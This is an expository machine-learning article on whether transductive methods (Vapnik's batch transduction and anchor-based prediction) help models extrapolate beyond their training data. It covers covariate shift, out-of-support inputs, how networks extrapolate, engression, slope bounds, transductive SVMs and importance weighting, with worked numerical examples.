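# Transductive approaches to extrapolation: can learners predict outside the range of their data?

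## What do induction, transduction and extrapolation mean?

In machine learning, extrapolation means predicting correctly outside the range of the training data. Ordinary models, which train once and then apply the same fixed rule to every new input, are often poor at it. Transductive approaches use the new inputs themselves, or a comparison between a new input and an old example, to help shape the prediction. Researchers have tried these methods in image recognition, robot control, materials science and language-model tasks. "Transductive" has two meanings in this work, and "outside the range" has several, so both terms need defining before the results can be understood.

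### Training data, loss and risk

Supervised learning starts from examples that each pair an input x with a label y, which may be a category or a number. Suppose a laboratory gives objects the same push and records how far they slide. The input is an object's mass, the label is the distance it slides, and every object in the training data weighs between 20 and 40 grams. Here, a model is a function f that predicts the distance from the mass.

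A loss function scores each prediction, for instance by the squared difference between the predicted and the true distance. The risk of f is its expected loss over all the inputs that some distribution can produce, R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]. We can't compute the risk directly because we don't know the distribution. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, described the usual remedy in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), which is to minimize the average loss on the training examples instead. Test data, which are not used to fit f, then show how well this worked. A small training loss doesn't tell us whether f predicts well for objects heavier than 40 grams, because the training examples include no such objects.

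### Induction, transduction and Vapnik's advice

Induction means learning one general rule from training data and applying it unchanged to every test input. Vapnik thought this was needlessly indirect. In his lecture slides, *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, he repeats advice that he dates to 1995: when solving a problem, "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Under this advice, someone who needs a function should not first estimate the full probability distribution of the data, and someone who needs the function's values at a few given points should not first estimate the whole function. For example, a laboratory that needs distances for five objects of known mass should predict those five distances without first fitting a curve that covers every possible mass.

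Vapnik defines transduction formally in a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, and traces the idea to the mid-1970s. The learner receives labelled examples and unlabelled test inputs, and has to label those test inputs with as few errors as possible. This can be called batch transduction, meaning that the unlabelled test inputs are available during learning and influence the predictions. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024) gives a typical modern example, predicting each author's main field in a network of co-authors. An inductive learner trains on the network for 2000–2004 and receives the 2005–2007 network only afterwards, while a transductive learner has the whole network from the start, with the test authors' fields hidden.

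Why should inputs without labels help? Vapnik's answer is that they make an infinite choice finite. Take rules that call an object "heavy" above some cut-off mass. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but 200 objects of different masses leave only 201 ways of dividing them, and two cut-offs that divide them identically are the same rule for all practical purposes. Now split the 200 objects at random into 100 training and 100 test objects. With probability at least 1 − η, Vapnik's bound holds for all these rules at once:

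test error ≤ training error + √((ln N − ln η) / ℓ)

Here N is the number of distinct divisions and ℓ the number of training examples. With N = 201, η = 0.05 and ℓ = 100, the added term is about 0.29. This is loose, but Vapnik argues that inductive bounds are looser still because they must allow for inputs not yet drawn. He considers it a greater advantage that a learner that has the test inputs can use them to rank the competing divisions, for example by preferring the boundary with the widest gap, or margin, to all the points, labelled and unlabelled.

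Vapnik's best numerical evidence comes from drug discovery. Entrants in the KDD Cup 2001, a data-mining contest, had to predict which molecules bind to a target, and were scored on the average of their accuracy on binders and their accuracy on non-binders. The winner scored 68%. Vapnik reports 74.5% for an inductive support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes) and 82.3% for a transductive one that also used the unlabelled test molecules. Binders made up 2.2% of the training set and almost 24% of the test set, so the gain came on data that differed from the training data. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one contest, and even the inductive machine beat the winner.

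The bound does not support extrapolation, because it assumes a random split of one pool. This is still the standard protocol in the theory, as the set-up of *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (2026) shows. Under a random split, the objects above 40 grams would all land in the test half only by bad luck. Vapnik also had a harder case in mind. He recalls in *Semi-Supervised Learning* that in the 1970s he and a colleague used one clinic's data to classify another clinic's patients, and that transduction improved the results significantly. He gives no figures there, and he admits that this kind of adaptation is not easy to formalize.

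Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, in *Learning by Transduction* (1998), define transduction as "inference from particular to particular" and focus on a single test input. Their procedure adds the new example to the training set twice, once with each of the two possible labels, and fits a support vector machine each time. In each fit, a few examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary. The new example is no more likely than any other to be a support vector, so if it becomes one under a given label, that is evidence against the label. The procedure gives a prediction and a confidence level, typically 90 to 95%. In a test on 100 handwritten 2s and 7s, the transductive method made five errors and left one case undecided, while the ordinary support vector machine made one error. Gammerman and his colleagues ended up using the ordinary machine for predictions and the transductive procedure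 only for confidence.

It is also unclear how far transduction differs from induction when there is only one test input. *Semi-Supervised Learning* ends with an invented discussion, modelled on real ones, in which a researcher objects that anyone can run a transductive procedure on every possible input in turn and get a function defined everywhere, which is what induction produces. Another researcher replies that the objection fails as soon as there is more than one unlabelled input. Gammerman and Vovk, in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (2007), concede that for plain predictions the distinction is "less than crisp". A workable test is whether the prediction for one input can change when the other test inputs change. Vapnik's zip-code example passes this test because one person wrote all the digits on an envelope, so a clear 7 helps a reader identify a doubtful 1.

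### The borrowed sense: predicting from an anchor

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, in *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023), use "transduction" in a different sense. Their model predicts from a stored training example, the anchor, and the difference between the new input and that anchor. For a 45-gram object, it might use a 38-gram training object as the anchor and a difference of 7 grams. The prediction h(x) becomes h̄(x − x′, x′), where x′ is the anchor. "Anchor-based prediction" describes this method better than "transduction".

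The method needs no batch of test inputs. Netanyahu and colleagues say they work in ordinary supervised learning, where the test inputs are "only revealed at test time". They use the word "transduction" for the form of their predictor, which expresses one example's label as a function of other, labelled examples. The parameters stay fixed after training and no test input affects the prediction for another, so in Vapnik's terms the method is inductive. The link to the 1998 paper is also weaker than the citation suggests. Netanyahu and colleagues credit it with the idea of comparing a test example with the training examples. In that paper, Gammerman and colleagues noted a resemblance to nearest-neighbour methods, which use the labels of the most similar training examples, but added that their own algorithm does not work by similarity.

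The two senses of transduction help with extrapolation in different ways. The laboratory can learn from a batch of test inputs that 45-gram objects are coming, but not how far they slide. Anchor-based prediction involves no advance notice of the test inputs and relies instead on an assumption about how labels change with the difference from an anchor.

### How far can test inputs depart from training inputs?

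The support of a distribution is the region of inputs that it can produce. In the mildest kind of shift, the support stays the same and only the frequencies change. Suppose 80% of the training objects weigh between 20 and 30 grams and 20% weigh between 30 and 40, spread evenly within each band, and these proportions swap in the test data. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because the mix of masses changes but the physics does not. The density ratio, meaning how much more likely an input is under the test distribution than under the training distribution, is 4 for the heavier band and ¼ for the lighter one. Each error therefore counts at most four times as much as before, so the test risk is at most four times the risk on the training distribution. Any upper bound on the density ratio limits the test risk in the same way.

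The argument fails for an object of 45 grams. This object is out-of-support, meaning that it lies in a region where the training distribution puts no probability, and the density ratio there has no upper limit. Two curves can agree perfectly from 20 to 40 grams and diverge at 41, one falling further and the other levelling off, and no amount of training data can distinguish them. This is why *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) treats the problem as ill-posed without assumptions that tie the new region to the old one. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) lists the usual approaches in work on shifting distributions: get data from the test distribution, assume that the test support lies inside the training support (which rules out the 45-gram object), or assume a causal structure.

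Out-of-combination inputs fall between these cases and are easier to handle. Each part of such an input occurs in training, but the parts never occur together. Suppose the laboratory also records shape, and its training data include cubes of every mass from 20 to 40 grams but balls only up to 30 grams. A 35-gram ball is then out-of-combination. This is a special case of out-of-support, since the training distribution gives such balls no probability, but the learner can sometimes predict from the familiar parts. If a ball always slides twice as far as a cube of equal mass, and a 35-gram cube slides 10 centimetres, the 35-gram ball will slide 20. Netanyahu and colleagues point out that without some such regularity, the out-of-combination problem may be just as hard as the general out-of-support one. They use anchors to turn the general problem into an out-of-combination one. A 45-gram object,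 for example, can be treated as a 38-gram anchor plus a difference of 7 grams. Both occur among the training pairs, but never together, because 45 grams is outside the training range.

### Inputs beyond the range, or outputs?

All this concerns the range of x. A prediction can also be outside the range of y, and either can happen without the other. Next year's tides fall on dates outside any existing record, yet almost every height they reach will have been measured before. Conversely, if a model is trained on rectangles with one side of at most 1 centimetre and the other of up to 10, in either orientation, no area in the data exceeds 10 square centimetres. A 10-by-10 square has an area of 100, although each of its side lengths is within the range of the data.

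Some models cannot predict values outside the range of their training labels, whatever the input. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) tests one such tree-based model by training it on inputs between 0 and 1 in each coordinate and then giving it inputs between 1.3 and 2. Its predictions stay within the training range, so it fails wherever the true values are higher. A chemist looking for a material stronger than any on record needs predictions above that range, even if every ingredient is familiar.

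### What "range" means in many dimensions

For a single number such as mass, the range of the data runs from the smallest value to the largest. The usual generalization to several numbers is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points. Each point in it is a weighted average of data points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Under this definition, a model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it.

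Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), applied the definition literally and showed that interpolation then almost never happens. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100 that threshold is already about 11 trillion examples, and for a small colour image from CIFAR, a standard test collection, d is 3,072.

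Even if real images vary in only a few ways, a new image can still be unlikely to lie in the hull of the training images, because that depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve in a plane, yet no point on it lies in the hull of any others. The same problem arises when learned features replace pixels. Balestriero and colleagues passed three image collections through a trained recognition network and kept a few of its 512 internal features, chosen at random. With 10 features, 90 to 95% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20, the share was between 21 and 52%, and with 30 it was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for the two collections of photographs.

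Yet such networks classify test images well. The paper concludes that lying outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will fail, and it calls for a better geometrical definition. The hull test ignores how far a point is from the hull. According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), CIFAR test images lie outside the training hull both before and after all their pixels are randomly shuffled, but the unshuffled images are much closer to it. The hull also includes gaps in the training data. If the training objects weighed 20 to 25 grams or 35 to 40, a 30-gram object would be inside the hull but still out-of-support.

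More important here, the hull is defined by a finite sample rather than by the distribution, so a new draw from the training distribution lies in the support with probability one, even if it falls far outside the hull. The 2021 result therefore concerns ordinary test images, drawn much as the training images were, and good performance on them is no evidence that a model can handle the 45-gram object. Later work sometimes conflates the hull with the support. For example, *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites the hull argument to motivate methods aimed at out-of-support prediction.

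Support is the better notion for the question of extrapolation, but it can be hard to determine. No finite sample shows exactly where it ends, and under a normal distribution no input is out-of-support, however improbable. Experimenters mostly avoid this difficulty by splitting the data along a variable they control. For instance, in most of their one-dimensional tests, Netanyahu and colleagues train on inputs from 20 to 40 and test on inputs from 10 to 20 and from 40 to 50, so it is clear which inputs are new.

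## What do ordinarily trained models predict outside their training range?

All the models in this section are inductive, and induction is the natural baseline for both batch transduction and anchor-based prediction. An inductive model's prediction for a 45-gram object depends mostly on how the model's functional form continues outside the training range.

### Trees hold a constant

A decision tree sorts inputs with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mass exceeds 38 grams, and makes one prediction for all the inputs in the same group. If 38 grams is the highest cut-off, a 39-gram object and a 400-gram object get the same prediction. Random forests average many trees, so their predictions also become constant outside the training range. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, illustrate this with a cubic curve and training inputs between −2 and 2. Their forest predicts a constant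 beyond each end, while a linear model continues in a straight line. They point out that this can be an advantage, because a forest never predicts outside the range of the observed labels.

### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, the activation. The most common activation is the ReLU, max(0, z). A ReLU unit outputs either zero (off) or the weighted sum itself (on). As long as no unit switches between off and on, the network is a linear function of its input. Far enough from the origin in any one direction, the units stop switching, so every ReLU network becomes linear along that direction.

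*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network's predictions usually become nearly linear not very far outside the training range. Its theorem covers two-layer networks in an idealized regime of infinite width and infinitesimal training steps. Along a fixed direction from the origin, the network's slope at distance t differs from a constant by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments on ordinary networks of various depths, widths and learning rates, a straight line fitted to the predictions outside the training range always accounted for more than 99% of their variation (R² above 0.99).

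A ReLU network can therefore match, outside its training range, only targets that are nearly linear along each direction from the origin. In the experiments, the networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They did well on linear targets, but only with suitable training data. A second theorem guarantees success on linear targets if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to positive values or held one fixed. Raw masses do not meet the theorem's condition because they are always positive.

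Networks with other activations extrapolate differently. Those with the S-shaped tanh activation become constant far from the data, according to a result summarized in *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds* (Hay and Sharon, 2024). In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks extrapolated successfully when the functions they computed had a shape similar to the target's. Tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh curve, given a wide enough training range, but not other functions. With a quadratic activation, two-layer networks extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer networks did not, because extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

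Even if the continuation is a straight line, its slope may be arbitrary. Shen and Meinshausen trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. They varied the number of layers from three to nine and restarted each network ten times from random weights. The fitted curves agreed within the training range but diverged outside it, and networks with more layers diverged more.

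### Deep networks often drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images and text become less like the training data, a network's predictions often approach a single value close to the "optimal constant solution". This is the best prediction a learner could make without seeing the input. Under squared error it is the average training label, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

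Kang and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets, using three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. The shifts included blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new customers. They measured each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs. The shift's score was the average probability the classifier gave to the right answer on the shifted inputs, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the predictions moved closer to the constant.

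The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, the weights in a trained layer respond strongly to a few directions, and the internal features of training inputs lie mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Second, each layer adds numbers called biases, which are the same for every input. When the signal fades, the biases determine the output. Kang and colleagues found that the combined effect of the biases was close to the optimal constant.

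This result is compatible with the straight-line extrapolation found by Xu and colleagues because the two concern different kinds of change to the input. Doubling an input keeps its direction, and a ReLU network without biases then doubles its output. Blurring a photograph keeps the pixel values within their usual range but changes the pattern, possibly to one that the weights barely respond to. In both cases, the network's predictions are correct only if the target happens to change in the same way.

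The evidence for the drift also has limits. The shift score shows only that two sets of inputs are distinguishable, not that one is out-of-support. The customer-review test included shifted examples only if the model had misclassified them, to amplify the shift. Some predictions also moved away from the constant. This happened with images altered to fool a digit classifier and with photographs of faces that had speckled noise added. The noise made a network overestimate people's ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

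Where the drift does occur, it can make a model cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer in a ten-class image task. The reward was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so a model that predicts the optimal constant will abstain. As they added more noise to the images, the networks abstained more often, while ordinary classifiers almost never did.

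Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) also write, in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, that inductive predictors typically saturate at the boundary of their experience. In their simulated example, a model trained on cannon shots at speeds of 30 to 60 has to predict a shot at 65. The inductive prediction falls short of the target, while their anchor-based alternative reaches it. "Saturate" describes trees and tanh networks well, but ReLU networks can just as easily overshoot.

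### Building in the right form

An inductive model can extrapolate if its user supplies the missing structure. The simplest way is to choose the right type of function, but a good fit within the training range doesn't prove that the choice was right. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, fitted straight lines to two artificial datasets, the first generated from a linear relationship and the second from a curved one. The typical errors within the training range were 0.31 and 0.30. Outside it, only the line fitted to the linear data remained accurate.

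Users can also build structure into a network. Xu and colleagues studied graph networks, which pass information between the connected nodes of a graph, on the task of finding shortest paths. A classic algorithm solves this task by repeating one step:

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the link from v to u)

If the network's architecture already takes the minimum, which is nonlinear, its trainable parts have to learn only the sum inside the brackets. That sum is linear, so ReLU networks can extrapolate it. Networks of this design did well on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and link lengths, whereas networks that added up the contributions of neighbouring nodes did not. Changing the inputs can also leave only linear steps to learn. In a test on predicting the motion of bodies under gravity, the network received each pair's mass and distance already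 combined as in Newton's law. This added no information, but it improved extrapolation to new masses and distances.

Graph networks also have a built-in symmetry, or equivariance. A function f is equivariant if a known change g to the input produces a known change to the output, f(g·x) = g·f(x). In a graph network, renumbering the nodes reorders the outputs. Another common case is equivariance to rotation. If the laboratory pushes all its training objects north, a model with rotation built in can also predict where an object will stop after a push to the east. Equivariance helps only with inputs that such a change can produce from familiar ones. It doesn't help with the 45-gram object, because no rotation makes an object heavier.

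If f(x) = f(x + 1) for all x, data from one full period determine the function everywhere. A network can incorporate periodicity through an activation such as Snake, x + sin²(βx), which Hay and Sharon describe. The network learns the frequency β from the data, and any error in β puts the predicted wave further out of step with each period.

### Limiting the slope

Pfister and Bühlmann assume only that the function's slope outside the training range stays between its lowest and highest slopes inside that range, which is a weaker assumption than an exact form. Those extreme slopes may occur anywhere in the training range, although Ousherovitch and Wang describe the assumption as a constraint at the boundary of the data.

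Suppose a 40-gram object slides 8 centimetres, and between 20 and 40 grams each extra gram shortens the slide by 0.2 to 0.6 centimetres. If the same limits hold above 40 grams, five more grams shorten the slide by 1 to 3 centimetres, so a 45-gram object slides between 5 and 7 centimetres. The midpoint, 6, minimizes the worst possible squared error. At 50 grams the interval widens to between 2 and 6. If the slope is the same everywhere in the training range, the two bounds coincide and the method continues the straight line. A second-order version takes the slope at a training point as known and limits the curvature instead.

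The assumption can fail even for simple physics. An object that receives a fixed impulse and slows down through friction slides a distance proportional to 1/mass². If a 40-gram object again slides 8 centimetres, each extra gram shortens the slide by 3.2 centimetres at 20 grams and by 0.4 at 40, and the curve keeps flattening after that. The first-order bounds put the distance at 45 grams at no more than 6 centimetres, but the true value is 6.3. The second-order bounds also narrowly exclude the true value.

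Pfister and Bühlmann tested the method on two real datasets, predicting the leaf mass of trees from crown area and the age of abalone from body measurements. They built intervals meant to contain 80% of the true values. When they held out whole ranges of crown area or body length, standard intervals contained too few of the true values in some splits. The intervals based on slope limits avoided this but were somewhat too wide. They take this as evidence that the assumption held for both datasets, while accepting that nobody can check it from the training data.

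### Using noise that enters before the curve

Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, uses noise in the training data to learn about the region beyond the training range. Standard regression assumes Y = g(X) + η, where the noise η is added to the output of the function g. Engression is designed for Y = g(X + η), where the noise is added to the input.

For example, suppose the laboratory records each object's nominal mass, and the actual mass can be up to 3 grams higher or lower. Some objects labelled "40 grams" really weigh 43, so their slides already show what happens beyond the recorded range. The difficulty is telling which slides these are. Heavier objects always slide less far, so the shortest slides among the nominal 30-gram objects come from those that weigh 33. These slides match the typical slide of nominal 33-gram objects, so the noise must extend to 3 grams. If the noise is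 the same at every nominal mass, the shortest slides at 40 grams must be typical of 43.

Ordinary regression averages the slides at each nominal mass and so discards this information. Engression instead learns the whole distribution of labels for each input. Its network takes the input x and a random number ε, and its output g(x, ε) is one possible label. Training minimizes the average of

|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ |g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|

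where ε and ε′ are independent random draws. The first term is small when the generated labels are close to the real one. On its own it would make all of them collapse onto the median, so the second term rewards spread. The expected loss is lowest only when the generated labels have the same distribution as the real ones. To make a prediction, the user draws many values of ε for the new input and takes the median or mean of the outputs.

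Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, this recovers g up to x_max + η_max, the largest training input plus the largest noise value, which is 43 grams in the example. More noise would raise this limit, and reaching 45 grams would require deviations of 5 grams. The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric, independent of the input, and added before g is applied, and that g is nonlinear and always rises or always falls. Up to the limit, the method recovers the median label for each input, but not necessarily the mean. For example, the mean for a nominal 41-gram object depends on the value of g at 44 grams, which is past the limit.

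If the noise enters after g, a short slide at 40 grams reflects only a disturbance in the distance and gives no information about heavier objects. The analysis of this case uses a quadratic curve observed at just two input values. Engression then approaches a straight line, which is wrong but stable, whereas ordinary regression can return any of infinitely many parabolas that fit equally well.

They also tested engression on real data from climate science, biology, public health and other fields. From 30 pairs of variables they made 590 configurations, each with training data from one end of the predictor's range and test data from the other. With settings chosen by cross-validation, engression's squared error was more than 10% above the best method's in 28% of the configurations. The figure was 83% for forests, 56% for neural networks trained on squared error and 54% for plain linear regression,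 so a straight line did about as well as a tuned network. Most of the pairs were tested in both directions, and the noise assumption cannot hold fully in both, so engression seems to tolerate some violation of it. But the 590 configurations are far from independent, since they all come from the same 30 pairs.

### Starting from a function known to be close

Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, assume a different kind of knowledge, an "anchor function" that is guaranteed to lie within a distance δ of the truth across the new region. This anchor is a complete function, such as a physical simulation, whereas an anchor in anchor-based prediction is a single training example from the old region. Pfister and Bühlmann use "anchor point" in a third sense, for the training input from which they calculate a bound.

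The true function must lie within δ of the anchor function, so any other function within δ of the anchor has an error of at most 2δ. If an ordinary fitted curve is farther than δ from the anchor, Hay and Sharon replace it with the nearest function within δ, and they prove that this always reduces the error. Suppose the anchor is a simulation accurate to within 3 centimetres between 40 and 50 grams, and the fitted curve differs from it by 4 centimetres. The correction moves the curve 1 centimetre towards the simulation, which, according to their formula, reduces the error by at least half a centimetre and at most one. These distances are overall measures for the whole region, so the error may still grow at some individual masses.

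The guarantee depends on how good δ is. If no trusted simulation exists, Hay and Sharon derive δ by multiplying the error within the training range by a factor for how much errors can grow outside it. This requires the true function to belong to a known family, and the factor rises steeply as the family becomes more flexible. For training masses of 20 to 40 grams and a new region from 40 to 50, their formula gives a factor of about 2 for straight lines. For polynomials of degree five, the factor is more than 170, so an error of 1 millimetre inside the range gives a δ of more than 170 millimetres, which guarantees almost nothing outside it. They also propose a smaller factor that holds with a chosen probability, if errors are equally likely to point in any direction within the family. They report substantial improvements on models of the Earth's magnetic field and on nonlinear oscillators.

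### What the user has to know

Each of these methods depends on knowledge about the region without data, which the training data alone cannot supply. The user must know which formula or symmetry continues to hold there, how steep the function can become, where the noise enters, or how far a simulation can be from the truth. The user can partly check such an assumption by hiding the heaviest training objects and predicting them from the rest, much as Pfister and Bühlmann did with crown areas and body lengths. If the hidden objects weigh 35 to 40 grams, accurate predictions show that the assumption holds in that range, but it may still fail at 45 grams.

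## What can unlabelled test inputs tell a learner?

Batch transduction, the only kind discussed here, gives the learner the unlabelled test inputs, which inductive methods lack. Their value depends on where they lie. If they come from the training distribution, they add little in the worst case. If they come from the same support but in different proportions, the learner can use them to tell which training examples matter most. If they lie outside the training support, they reveal nothing about the labels unless some assumption links labels to input positions.

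### With no shift, little gain in the worst case

Theorists usually measure ordinary learning by the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard. The learner receives independent examples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule whose error on new inputs from that distribution is at most ε. In the realizable setting, some rule in a known class labels every example correctly.

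*PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (Dughmi, 2025) compares this standard with a simplified form of transduction. An adversary picks n labelled examples, and one of the labels is hidden at random. The learner sees all n inputs and the other n − 1 labels, and must predict the hidden one. Its error is the probability of a wrong prediction on the worst dataset the adversary could pick.

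Suppose an object counts as "medium" if its mass lies between two unknown limits. A careful learner calls the unlabelled object medium only if its mass lies between those of two objects already labelled medium. The learner can be wrong only if the object is the lightest or heaviest of the medium ones, so the error is at most 2/n, or 1% for 200 objects. Dughmi generalizes this to limits that form a rectangle in d dimensions, where the error is at most 2d/n.

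In the realizable setting, this game and PAC learning need the same number of examples up to low-order factors, because a learner for either can be turned into a learner for the other.

A PAC learner can play the game by training on n examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n − 1 labelled ones, then applying the resulting rule to the remaining input. If the draws came from all n examples, the test example would be one more draw from the same pool, and the average error would be at most ε + δ. About 37% of the time (1/e), the n training draws would miss the test example, as they always do in the game. Even if all the errors fell in those cases, the average error in them would be at most about e(ε + δ), or 2.7 times as large as the original bound.

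In the other direction, a learner gets n − 1 labelled training examples and one new input, all from the same distribution. As in the game, any of the n examples was equally likely to be the new one, so a learner with error ε in the game also has an average error of ε here. PAC learning requires a small error with high probability. Repeated runs on fresh samples achieve this. Each run has an error of at most 2ε with probability at least one half, so the chance that ten runs all exceed 2ε is below one in a thousand. A few held-out examples then identify a good run. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) gives a conversion that needs fewer examples. In the form stated in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), if the error in the game is at most K/n for every n, then C(K + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for PAC learning, where C is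 a constant. For the medium objects, K is 2.

Seeing the test input in advance therefore can't save many labels in the worst case. If it could, the conversion would produce an inductive learner that saved almost as many.

The comparison is harder if no rule in the class is perfect. Dughmi could not rule out that, with more than two possible labels, the game needs about 1/ε times as many examples as PAC learning. In *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transduction*, Dewasurendra (2026) proved that the game needs more examples by at most logarithmic factors. The proof uses a learner that ignores about a quarter of the labels it can see. The test example is then a random member of a large block whose labels the learner does not use, so standard arguments about random samples apply.

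These results apply to a single test input and a learner that may use any rule. Dughmi notes that transduction and induction are not equivalent in general when either condition fails.

### Clusters can stand in for labels

Real data are rarely the worst case. El-Yaniv and Pechyony (2009) point out in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications* that a transductive learner can choose its set of candidate rules after seeing all the inputs, whereas an inductive learner must fix the set beforehand. This helps if the positions of the inputs give information about their labels, such as when the data form clusters and each cluster has one label.

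Suppose the laboratory has to tell wooden objects from metal ones by mass, and its only labelled examples are a wooden object of 22 grams and a metal one of 38. An ordinary support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between them, at 30 grams. The unlabelled test objects weigh either 20 to 32 grams or 36 to 40. A transductive support vector machine moves the boundary to 34 grams, in the gap between these two clusters. If the lighter cluster is all wood, this corrects the labels of the objects between 30 and 32 grams.

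The transductive machine chooses the boundary and the test labels together, by minimizing

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ + C\* Σ ξⱼ\*

Here w is the vector of weights that defines the boundary, and a smaller ‖w‖ means a wider margin. Each ξᵢ is the penalty for a labelled example that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side, and each ξⱼ\* is the same penalty for a test input under its guessed label. The constants C and C\* set how much these two penalties count, respectively.

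With 100 test inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, too many to try. Thorsten Joachims's *Transductive Inference for Text Classification using Support Vector Machines* (1999) gave a practical algorithm. It starts with the ordinary machine's predicted labels and swaps pairs of them whenever a swap lowers the total, while gradually raising C\*. Joachims reported large gains in sorting documents by topic, especially when few documents were labelled. On some tasks the method cut the number of labels needed to a twentieth. Self-training and entropy methods for neural networks later relied on much the same assumption about clusters.

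Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, formalizes the assumption. For a random input x, the probability that some other input's label differs from x's by more than λ times the distance between them must be at most φ(λ), where φ is a given function. If φ(λ) falls quickly as λ grows, labels change abruptly only where inputs are rare.

Unlabelled inputs can reduce error substantially in favourable cases. According to *Semi-Supervised Learning: the Case When Unlabeled Data is Equally Useful* (2020), under certain conditions on the distribution, the error is proportional to 1/n with n labelled examples alone, and adding about n^(1+γ) unlabelled examples reduces it to the order of 1/n^(1+γ). With 100 labelled examples and γ = ½, adding 1,000 unlabelled inputs would reduce the error from 1/100 to 1/1,000, ignoring constants.

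The assumption can also increase errors. If the objects between 28 and 32 grams are metal, the transductive boundary at 34 mislabels all of them, while the ordinary boundary at 30 mislabels only those below 30.

### Reweighting within the training support

Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. Let p_train and p_test be the two input distributions, w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x) the density ratio, and ℓ(x) the expected loss of a model f at input x. If p_train(x) is above zero wherever p_test(x) is, then

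R_test(f) = Σ p_test(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_train(x) w(x) ℓ(x) = E_train[w(x) ℓ(x)]

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. The test risk is therefore a weighted average of losses on training inputs, and a learner can estimate it without any test labels. This is importance weighting. If w(x) is never more than κ, replacing it by κ gives the bound

R_test(f) ≤ κ R_train(f)

In the earlier example, where 80% of the training objects but only 20% of the test objects weigh 20 to 30 grams, the weights are ¼ for that band and 4 for the heavier one. Suppose the laboratory must choose between two models with these average losses:

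| Model | Loss at 20–30 g | Loss at 30–40 g | Training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ordinary training selects A. A's weighted training loss is 0.8 × ¼ × 1 + 0.2 × 4 × 6 = 5, which equals its test risk, so a learner that uses the weights selects B instead. The bound, with κ = 4, guarantees only that A's test risk is at most 8.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the bound is exact. In a version with convenient numbers, the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the labels are positive except between 0.7 and 0.9. The model must predict positive below a single cut-off and negative above it. The cut-off that best fits the training data is 0.7, which gets only the top tenth of inputs wrong, a training error of 10%. If all the test inputs lie in that top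 tenth, the density ratio there is 10 and the test error is 10 × 10%, or 100%. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 1 and reduces the test error to zero.

In both examples the model cannot be accurate everywhere, and the test inputs show where accuracy matters. Ben-David observes that if a learner can make its training error arbitrarily small, the bound ensures a small test error even without test inputs.

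The guarantee for a reweighted loss weakens as the largest weight, κ, grows. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) assumes that the weights are known and the losses lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed model and m training examples, the weighted training loss is then within κ√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the test risk, with probability at least 1 − δ. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.04 if κ = 1 and 0.17 if κ = 4. The learner needs 16 times as many examples with κ = 4 to get the same margin as with κ = 1.

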